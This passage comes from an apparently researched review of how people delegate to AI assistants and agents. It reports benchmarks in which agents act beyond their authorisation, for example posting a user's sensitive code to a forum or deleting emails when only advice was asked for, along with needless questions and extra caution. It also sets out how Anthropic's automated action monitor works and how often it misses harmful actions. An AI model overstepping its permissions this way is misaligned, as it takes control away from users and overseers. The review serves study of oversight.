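None of those studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so something else about the experiments could explain the difference. Fügener and colleagues made that comparison in 2021, with 289 workers on the picture task. Feedback after every picture had almost no effect, as people delegated 12.4% of the pictures with it and 12.0% without. But both groups labelled only about 54% correctly, a far lower share than the workers in 2018, so many of them may not have been trying. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, everyone got feedback in every round and still revised their opinions too slowly.

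Jussupow, Hinz and Bauer (2025) provide better evidence for explanations. In two experiments, people with expertise in the subject made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Those who first received a general explanation of how the AI makes its predictions became better at judging their own ability, which Fügener and colleagues had found people do poorly. They also delegated more often and more effectively. An explanation given once, before the work starts, takes much less of a user's attention than one attached to every answer.

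The evidence for training is weaker. Teaching workers the delegation rule raised their accuracy by about 2 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Fügener and colleagues also cite earlier research in which training barely improved metaknowledge and trained experts sometimes had less of it than novices. However, a few minutes of explanation is a poor test of what someone might learn from months of work with the same assistant.

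Designers can also rely less on the person's judgement about whom to trust by dividing a task in advance, so that each party does the part it is better at. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used this approach, too few for a clear result, but in the 2026 analysis a division of labour was associated with better results for the person and AI together. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that experiments with a division of labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

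A formula can also combine answers that people and AI give separately. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined diagnoses from physicians and language models in this way. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that the combinations were more accurate than either group alone across more than 2,100 written cases, because people and models tend to make different mistakes. People can therefore still improve on a strong AI's results, even though they rarely do so by editing its answers. But this method saves no labour, since at least one physician has to diagnose every case.

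### What happens to unaided skill

All these experiments measured performance while the AI was available. It also matters whether people get worse without it, since some may have to take over from the AI or check its work.

Krzysztof Budzyń and others studied doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Yao, these doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI afterwards.

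A fall of about a fifth is large, but the patients, the doctors' workload or something else may also have changed between the two periods. The comparison also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or were just paying less attention. A doctor who has come to expect a marker on the screen might look less carefully without one, but recover after a few days. The figures also leave out the procedures done with AI, so they don't show whether patients were worse off overall.

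Randomised experiments give stronger evidence of harm, though mostly to people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and others found that giving high school mathematics students a standard ChatGPT interface raised their grades in practice sessions by 48% but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints avoided the loss. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found that AI help lowered the average quiz scores of programmers learning a new software library. Those who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug their code scored far lower. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

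Yao studied practice over a much longer period, using records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from three signs: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick corrections after a failure. Some of these people had reached the finals of elite contests that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person.

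Among people outside the elite contests, those with a stronger AI-like pattern had smaller gains in the site's skill rating after ChatGPT appeared. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with 18 fewer points, or about 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among the elite contestants. Elite contestants who had entered competitive programming since mid-2021 and had shifted furthest towards the pattern even did slightly better in a team contest without AI. Yao concludes that some people use AI to practise while others use it instead of practising, and that qualifying rounds keep out the second group.

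The data fit this account but don't establish it. The change in habits didn't coincide with the release of either AI tool Yao considered. It was also absent on the easiest problems, where AI should have helped most, which suggests that something else partly explains the pattern. The difference between the two groups is barely significant, and when Yao included less active users, the elite contestants showed a loss too. The favourable contest result comes from only 67 people. If the qualifying rounds merely select people who practise well, the results don't show that AI made anyone better or worse.

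AI help doesn't always weaken people's skills. Yao cites a call-centre study in which workers handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it. Chess players who trained with computers gained roughly 11 rating points a year. But a chess computer plays as the opponent, so players still have to find their own moves, whereas a coding assistant can supply the whole solution.

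### The cost of dividing work by present skill

The rules that compare skills, from Guinn's in 1996 to learning to defer, give each task to whoever would do it better now. If people lose skill at work they no longer do, such rules can leave them unable to oversee that work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant gets 10% of the replies to clients wrong and the manager gets 15% wrong, so the rule gives every reply to the assistant and the manager checks them. While she is in practice, she catches 60% of its mistakes, and 4 of every 100 replies go out wrong. After a year without writing any, she catches only 30%, and 7 go out wrong. If writing 10 of every 100 replies herself had kept her in practice, 5.1 would go out wrong: 3.6 with the assistant's mistakes and 1.5 with her own, which nobody checks. The table repeats this calculation for better assistants.

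| Assistant's error rate | Assistant writes all, manager in practice | Assistant writes all, manager out of practice | Manager writes ten and stays in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

A rule based on present skill compares the second column with the last, so it never gives her a reply to write. But without practice she ends up in the third column. By then she also writes worse replies, so measuring her skill again will only strengthen the case for leaving her out. Bainbridge described this process in control rooms, but here the loss of skill also seems to confirm that the allocation rule was right.

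In the last row, the assistant makes so few mistakes that the manager's practice replies add more errors than her better checking removes. The case for practice then depends on rare failures doing much more harm than an ordinary bad reply, or on the chance that the assistant will be unavailable. It also depends on how quickly people lose the ability to spot mistakes, which the colonoscopy study did not measure. That study measured how well doctors did the task themselves. Doing a tenth of the work may not be enough to preserve either skill.

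## When AI agents should act, ask or stop (2023 to 2026)

LookOut did only one job, and its worst mistake was an unwanted draft. The AI agents of 2026 can attempt almost anything a person does on a computer. The manager's assistant could now write to the unhappy client, cancel another meeting to free Monday morning, and offer a discount. The manager couldn't undo that offer as easily as she could delete a draft.

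Vague instructions therefore do more damage than they used to. As Shome, Krishnan and Das point out in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2026), a user who words a request to a chatbot badly may have to send another message. But an agent can take many steps, some of them irreversible, before the user finds out that it misunderstood.

An agent may also lack permission even when it knows what the user wants. The manager wants the client to calm down, and a discount would probably help, but she never said the assistant could offer one. Horvitz's 1999 thresholds can't determine whether the assistant is allowed to make that decision. LookOut hardly needed a rule about permission, because the user saved every appointment herself.

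### Asking for a fact and asking for permission

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats asking for a fact and asking for permission as separate responses, alongside acting and refusing, because they call for different remedies. If an assistant doesn't know which Monday the manager means, it might find out by searching her email more thoroughly. If it wants to offer a client 10% off, it may need to ask her even when it has every relevant fact, and a search will turn up permission only if she gave it earlier.

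Horvitz's principle 5, to ask the user when an important doubt remains, works only if the program detects the doubt. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people new to agents use two commercial ones, Operator and Manus, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. One participant complained that the agent had never asked about the number of beds or the view from the room. Another explained that "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Some participants were happy for the agent to outline a whole presentation, while others wanted a say in each slide, but the agents mostly left everyone out. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how common these problems are.

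Mixing the two kinds of question also causes problems. In one of Pochampally's tests, agents got the same go-ahead reply whenever they ended a turn with a question. They carried out the action after 117 of 120 plain requests for permission. The other 107 questions offered alternatives, asked about timing or combined permission with a request for facts. The agents went ahead after only a third of the timing questions, which is reasonable, since "yes" doesn't answer "Shall I send it now or after lunch?" To get approval quickly, an assistant should settle the facts first.

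### DelegationBench

Pochampally mainly wanted to find out whether the usual test of an agent's judgement can be trusted. In that test, researchers describe a situation and a proposed action, ask a model whether to go ahead, and count how often its answer matches people's. DelegationBench, from October 2026, has 156 short scenarios of this kind, about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Ninety-six of them form 48 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair are designed to differ in one feature. The others include cases with a missing fact, paraphrases, and cases where alarming words describe something harmless, such as permanently deleting a disposable cache file.

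Three computer science students labelled every scenario, and ten models judged each one five times. The best model agreed with the students' majority on 73.4% of the scenarios and the worst on 50.6%. A program that always asked for permission would have agreed with them on 47.7%.

Pochampally then wrote a keyword rule that requires no understanding of the text. It asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information. Otherwise, it asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the user's instruction. If neither condition is met, it acts. This rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, whereas the models' rates of acting moved in the expected direction in 22 to 34. Pochampally chose the keywords after seeing the scenarios, so the rule would probably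 do badly on new ones. It still shows that a program can score well while missing differences that should affect its decision. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a similar weakness. It had the highest agreement of all, yet it acted just as often when the stakes were high as when they were low.

The pairs directly test Horvitz's principle 4, on weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties. A model that follows this principle should act less often when a mistake would do more harm. The table shows how closely the ten models followed it.

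| What changes within the pair | Example | Change in how often the models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The user no longer asks for the action | "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" becomes a request to check the calendar for conflicts | 78 to 100 points lower |
| The action becomes irreversible | Moving a file to the Trash becomes deleting it for good | 17 to 63 points lower |
| A mistake becomes more costly | Varies by scenario | 0 to 65 points lower |
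| Other people will see the result | Varies by scenario | 17 points lower to 2 points higher |

The figures for irreversibility and cost are unreliable because 13 of the 24 pairs that tested them also changed something else. When Pochampally excluded those 13 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes fell from 42 points to 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose to 100. The small effect of visibility is a concern for anyone whose assistant writes to clients, though it also comes from only 12 pairs.

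The models were stricter than the students about actions that nobody had requested. In 8 of the 12 pairs about scope, most of the students would still have let the agent act when the user had asked for something narrower. They may have thought that a user would welcome the extra help, but a manager who only asked about a meeting might object if the assistant moved it.

Pochampally also presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent ways, for example with the options in a different order, in fewer words or with no list of options. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of acting shifted by at most 4.2 points, while GPT-OSS-20B's shifted by as much as 52.5. A designer who sets an agent's level of caution using one wording can't assume that the agent will be equally cautious under another.

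The most worrying result was that every model asked the user less often when doing the work itself than when judging a proposed action. Pochampally tested this by turning the same 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, without showing the models the proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, although it could have asked at any time.

The models were free to choose safer actions that needed no approval, but such choices can't explain most of the drop. Depending on the model, they used the tool for the proposed action in 60% to 84% of cases, and two reviewers who checked a sample estimated that about 95% of those calls did what the proposal would have done. More likely, the question "should you do this?" itself encouraged the models to hesitate. But the two tests differed in several ways, including the answer format, so Pochampally can't say which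 difference mattered.

The human labels are the weakest part of the benchmark. All three students agreed on only 79 scenarios, while they split two to one on 70 and reached no majority on seven. Each student matched the other two only 74% to 80% of the time, so a model that scores 73% may have little room to improve. A model's score changed by up to 25 points depending on which student's answers were used as the standard, though the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The majority answer was "ask for a fact" only eight times and "refuse" once, which is too few to compare models on either. The scenarios are also invented, and students' preferences may differ from a manager's.

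The models did far better when written rules said what the agent was allowed to do. Three of them averaged at least 97% accuracy on cases where the right decision followed from an explicit policy, and all six of their mistakes were needless questions. The manager could therefore solve much of her problem with an instruction such as "Ask me before you write to a client." But she can't foresee every case, and a model that nearly always follows a rule can still break it. If a single wrong email would be a disaster, the software should block the assistant from sending it.

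### How often agents overstep

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents only while the agents were working. In their example, a user asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of recommendations, but it has already archived and deleted some of the emails. She loses nothing important, so the agent would pass a test that checks only for harm, even though it acted when she had asked for advice.

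Zhang and colleagues based their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, on 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. They turned these into 286 tasks, and for each they specified what the user asked for, what would count as finishing and which actions the user had not authorised. The agent could always finish without taking those actions, but nothing prevented it from taking them. Each task also included some pressure to overstep, which might come from the user's settings, a file, a message or the agent's memory.

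They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort with three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something unauthorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. In one task, an agent was supposed to look up a compilation error on a forum. It posted a reply there from the user's account, including sensitive code. It then reported the correct fix, so a test that measured only task completion would have counted the run as a success.

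Overall, agents overstepped about as often with high reasoning effort (19.1%) as with low (19.3%). They did so slightly less often when the action would do direct harm (17.9%) than when it wouldn't (20.8%), but this difference could be chance. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they encountered planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Developers have put a lot of work into resisting such attacks, and perhaps less into keeping agents from going slightly too far when there is no attack.

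Zhang and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. They built every task around a known kind of failure and added a temptation, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But they may also have missed some unauthorised actions, because they counted only those they had listed in advance.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the harness and the type of task. Making agents ask more might not help as much, because agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways. The simulated user also replied to every question and always refused unauthorised proposals, whereas a busy manager might approve one without reading it.

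The two benchmarks suggest that models recognise limits better than they keep to them. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both. When it judged proposed actions, its rate of acting was at least 78 points lower if the user hadn't requested the action. It still overstepped in 13.5% to 18.9% of runs on Zhang and colleagues' tasks, depending on the harness. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the gap Pochampally found between judging and acting.

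### When to show a code suggestion

In both benchmarks, the user had given the agent a task. Horvitz also wanted software to offer help that nobody had requested, and programmers now often get such offers. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, displays a suggestion in grey text when the programmer pauses. She can accept it by pressing a key or reject it by continuing to type.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, with Horvitz as a co-author, adapted the 1999 rule to this case by measuring everything in time. A suggestion takes time to check, and perhaps time to wait for. If she accepts it, she may still have to edit it, but she doesn't have to write the code from scratch. In simplified form, the program should show the suggestion only if the probability that she will accept it is above

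p* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a suggestion takes 4 seconds, editing it takes 10, waiting takes 1, and writing the code by hand takes 30. The threshold is then (4 + 1) ÷ (30 − 10), or 25%. For a faster programmer who could write the same code in 16 seconds, it is 5 ÷ 6, or about 83%, so the program should nearly always leave her alone. Unlike the original rule, this one explicitly accounts for the user's skill.

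In practice, Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate the times. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers spent checking suggestions, so they used only the probability of acceptance and hid the suggestions that programmers were very unlikely to accept. Their method first uses only the code and the recent history, since someone who has just rejected thirty suggestions will probably reject the next. If that isn't enough to decide, it generates the suggestion and uses that too.

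The researchers tested the method on records of 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. It could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of that quarter. The other 5%, about one in 80 of all the suggestions, were ones programmers had accepted. GitHub later built a minimal version of the method into Copilot.

Another result supports principle 3, that a program should time its services around the user's attention. In an earlier study, 21 programmers had reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking about their code or looking something up. A model's accuracy in predicting whether they would accept a suggestion rose from 62% to 84% when it was given these labels. The programmers already knew which suggestions they had accepted when they applied the labels, so hindsight may have inflated the improvement. Copilot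 also can't detect these states from keystrokes.

Because Mozannar and colleagues replayed old records, they couldn't measure whether programmers would have worked faster or felt less interrupted with fewer suggestions. They also found that acceptance is a poor measure of usefulness, because using it to choose which suggestion to show could favour fragments over complete pieces of code. Fragments are easy to accept but save less work, so a program trained this way could get more suggestions accepted while providing less of the real value that principle 1 requires.

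### Remembering how a user likes to be consulted

Principle 12 is to keep learning by observing the user. For everyday assistants, this includes learning when and how the user wants to hear from them. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on simulated weeks in the lives of 1,000 invented people and had it adjust to each real user from simple feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses and reported more trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. These are opinions about test scenarios, so they don't show that the assistant improved anyone's daily life.

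The preferences in that study include hearing about deliveries only after 6 p.m. and always being asked before a purchase of more than $50. An assistant can safely learn the delivery rule from experience, since a mistake is merely annoying. The purchase rule is about permission, and learning it by trial and error means spending the user's money without approval at least once. Tang and colleagues' ban on inferring permission from past behaviour would rule out learning the purchase rule this way.

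Assistants are not yet good at learning either kind. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) presented a benchmark in which an assistant works with four simulated users over 99 sessions spanning four months. They modelled the users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, but changed names and places so that the assistant couldn't rely on what it knew about the shows. Each user had 14 preferences on matters such as autonomy, reply length and unrequested contact, with separate settings for work and private life. The users never stated their settings and only reacted to what the assistant did. Five of each user's settings changed after something had gone wrong.

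At the end, an assistant with no memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with about 45% for guessing. Three memory systems that search past conversations for relevant passages did no better, at about 50%. A simpler system, which kept its notes in one file that the assistant read in full each time, reached 59%. When the researchers told the assistant the right setting, it almost always chose it, so the main difficulty was getting the information to the assistant when it had to decide.

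Searching earlier conversations failed because it matched them to the subject of the user's latest request, which retrieved what the assistant did but rarely how the user felt about it. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. One system retrieved the reminder but not the objection, and the assistant then chose a high level of unrequested contact. Principle 11, to remember recent interactions, therefore requires more than keeping a record of them.

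The notes file had a different fault. It helped the assistant keep up with changes but also led it to apply preferences in the wrong place. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, the assistant got both right in only 14% of cases, compared with 22% without memory. If the manager had told such an assistant to stop asking her about family dinners, it might also have booked the next client dinner without asking. Habits were also hard to override. One assistant correctly chose to hide its reasoning but still added a section explaining why it had picked a certain day. There were only four users, all simulated, so the percentages may not apply to real people, but the retrieval problem probably does.

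Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, make a more basic criticism of proactive software, including Horvitz's. They argue that such programs decide whether to act on a task they have already identified, but rarely check whether the task itself leaves something out. Suppose the manager wants a meeting to calm the client, and the assistant has seen an invoice showing that her company overcharged the client. The assistant would help most by mentioning the invoice, but it will never do so if its rule considers only whether she wants a meeting.

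Kaur and colleagues recognise that an assistant free to raise anything could become unbearable. They borrow a model from research on employees, in which a zone of discretion surrounds a job's fixed duties. Inside the zone, people should show initiative because others can correct their mistakes, and beyond it they overreach. Mentioning an invoice is well inside the zone, but refunding the client is outside it. The proposal is sensible, but it comes from a position paper, and designers would still have to draw the boundary for each job.

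### Google DeepMind's framework for delegation

Agents also hand work to other agents, and sometimes to people. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework of rules for this. They define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job. They report no experiment testing the framework.

The agent first divides the task until somebody can check the result of each part. It then looks for a person or an agent to do each part, preferably through a market in which candidates bid. The choice depends on capability, cost, the risk of failure, speed and how much private information the work would expose. How much freedom the chosen person or agent gets depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake and how easily anyone can check the result.

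Suppose the manager asks her assistant to arrange a visit by the client. It is easy to check that a hotel is under a price limit, and she can cancel the booking, so a cheap agent can find and book one alone. A non-refundable flight needs her approval. The apology that comes with the invitation is largely a matter of judgement, and she can't take it back once it is sent, so she should probably write it herself. Under the framework, small, routine jobs should skip the whole procedure, since negotiating and checking could take more effort than the work.

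This covers more of the original question than the 1999 rule did. It compares candidates' skills, considers how busy they are, and makes some room for willingness, since people can decline to bid. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that workers are often treated badly when software assigns their tasks, and cite research linking such systems in ride-hailing and logistics to stress and worse jobs.

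An agent that delegates work to another should pass on less authority than it has. The assistant may have access to the manager's email, calendar and company card. If it uses a travel agent program, it should pass on only the dates and a spending limit, and if that program uses another to find the hotel, it should pass on even less. Then a mistake or break-in at the hotel program can't affect her email. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but for high-stakes work they would get access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate.

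Accountability passes back up the chain. If the hotel program books the wrong week, the travel program answers to the assistant for the error and can seek compensation from the hotel program. The assistant must check the travel program's own work and confirm that it verified the hotel booking. The manager can't inspect every link in a long chain, so Tomašev and colleagues propose stopping points called liability firebreaks. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask her to renew its authority. They also warn against including a person in the chain merely to take the blame for decisions that person can't control.

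Some of this is hard to put into practice. An agent can accept liability only if a company or an insurer will pay. Bids are useful only if the bidders can predict how well they will do, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models are often overconfident. An agent could also build an excellent record by taking only easy jobs. Requiring checkable results may distort the work, since the assistant can confirm that the client received an apology but not that the apology repaired the relationship.

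The framework also includes a remedy for the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge and that some of the experiments on AI assistance found. People would sometimes do tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, so that they stay able to judge the results. Junior staff would get tasks slightly beyond their ability, with AI support that gradually falls away as they improve. Otherwise, agents will take over the simple, repetitive work that beginners learn from, and in time there will be fewer experts to supervise the agents.

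Tomašev and colleagues don't say how much efficiency is worth giving up to keep people in practice, or how many tasks that would take.

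## How people supervise agents in daily use (2025 to 2026)

Tomašev and colleagues proposed how people ought to delegate to agents. Companies that run agents can also see how people actually delegate, because every request and action leaves a record. The largest published records come from Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. A user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic sells the product and did most of the analysis. Programming is also easier to check than most work, because people can run the code and see what happens.

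### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to analyze about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The model listed every meaningful decision in a session, classified each as planning or execution, and credited it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

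That is close to the partnership Licklider hoped for in 1960, in which people set the goals and computers do the routine work. But execution isn't always routine. If the manager tells her assistant to find the client a slot on Monday, the assistant may decide which of her other meetings to move, and she may care more about that than about the slot. In the percentages, that decision counts no more than the choice of a file name.

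The method also misses anything that never reaches the transcript. If Claude suggests an approach and the user types "fine" after thinking hard about it, the model classifying the session has only that word to go on. Anthropic says that human labels may not be a reliable standard for sessions this long and complex. Its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake. The data can't show whether the right party made each decision, because nobody measured how well the other would have decided.

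Users who knew the subject got more work from each instruction. The model rated their expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she specified the right accounting rules for a script and caught its mistakes. An expert's prompt typically led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice's.

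Much of this gap comes from differences in the work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the scale came with about 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output. Experts' sessions also succeeded in a way Anthropic could verify, such as by passing tests, about twice as often as novices' sessions. Some of that link may come from how expertise was measured, since a user whom Claude keeps correcting will look like a novice.

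In these sessions, experts handed over more work at a time, probably because they could say exactly what they wanted and could tell when they hadn't got it. A rule that compared only skill at the task might instead tell experts to keep more of the work.

People also tend to keep the lead when they chat with an AI. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked with little or no human input in 18%. The AI worked with this little input in 59% of conversations about making presentation slides and 5% of those about personal medical questions.

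How people supervised AI varied with the stakes. They substantially reworked its output in 46% of trivial tasks and 60% of consequential ones, but in only 52% of tasks where a mistake would be irreversible or do severe harm. People mainly asked for explanations in 21% of these highest-stakes tasks, compared with 11% of consequential ones. Shao and colleagues first describe these requests as people scrutinising the output closely before relying on it, but later warn that they might weaken oversight where it matters most. The data fit both interpretations, since someone who asks a chatbot to explain a contract clause may be checking it or may not know enough to change it.

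These categories are also less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Shao and colleagues tested each measure on ten public conversations, and the model's labels at first matched their own only 56% of the time. They then reworded its instructions until all the labels matched, which is weak evidence that it labeled the other quarter of a million conversations correctly. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that some questions worked well on public conversations but produced misleading categories on real ones. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

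### From approving to interrupting

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve its actions one by one unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one user message), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

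Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A beginner who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but other explanations could fit the same figures. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic notes. People who distrust the agent probably give up long before their 750th session, which would raise the share of unapproved work even if nobody changed their habits. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.

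Watching also becomes harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The vigilance studies Bainbridge cited suggest that people are unlikely to watch a quiet screen attentively for that long.

The agent can make up for some of this by stopping itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. Asking more when the work is harder fits Horvitz's principle 5, but Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

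Other companies build agents on Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million actions by such agents, about 0.8% (roughly 8,000) seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People seemed to have some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits on human involvement, because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none.

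### What approval prompts catch

An approval prompt protects the user only if she reads it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Careful users could still approve 97% of requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of requests. To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a programming study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

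Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The person would have added almost nothing to the check.

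Fatigue seems to explain part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although those who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even early on, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Many may not have recognised the danger, or may not have expected any in a test.

The setting makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. The testers used an environment the vendor had set up for the study, so none of their own files were at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what was under test. The vendor was also paying them to finish tasks, which gave them a reason to keep clicking. A programmer working on her own project has more to lose and knows which folder she must not delete. But she may also have clicked "approve" thousands of times without anything going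 wrong.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little unless we also know how often auto mode stops harmless work. Anthropic had separately measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for its own employees' actions, using an earlier version.

The difference between commands and plans suggests that human review is more useful for plans. Users usually know better than the agent what they want done, so they are well placed to review a plan. Another program may be better at judging whether a command is safe, and requests to approve commands can come dozens of times a day. This matches the session data, in which users made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution to Claude.

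But a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind or wants something simpler, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean she noticed a danger. Anthropic doesn't report whether people reject the plans that would do harm. A fairer comparison would hide a dangerous step in a plan and count how many testers noticed it.

### Automated review by default

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how Claude Code checks an agent's actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder. A language model reviews most other actions against more than twenty rules, including rules on destroying data, sending it to outsiders and changing shared systems. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

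The review has two stages, which illustrate the trade-off behind Horvitz's thresholds. The first stage is quick and leans towards blocking. It missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, but it also stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage is slower and reconsiders whatever the first one stops, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to, a mistake agents also make. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The difficulty of judging permission may be why the check missed more of these real actions than of the planted commands, which were obviously dangerous. Another possible reason is that the engineers had time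 to improve the check before the tester study.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. In auto mode, Claude no longer asks the user to approve each action. If a check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval each time. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, ordinary actions have moved from level 5, where they happen only if the user approves, to level 6 or higher, where they happen unless the user steps in.

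For many people, auto mode, the new default, means more supervision. Previously, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Auto mode disables the broadest of these rules. It also blocks some actions outright, such as sending secrets to an outside service, and a user who wants to take a blocked action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

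Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in how careful they were or in the work they were doing. Flagged sessions are also unusual by definition.

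All this evidence concerns programming, so it gives only limited support to the October change. A check can learn to flag deleting a company's database as dangerous, but it may not flag a discount offered to the manager's client. Even for programming, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The programmer Simon Willison agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

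### Shared plans, undo and levels of autonomy

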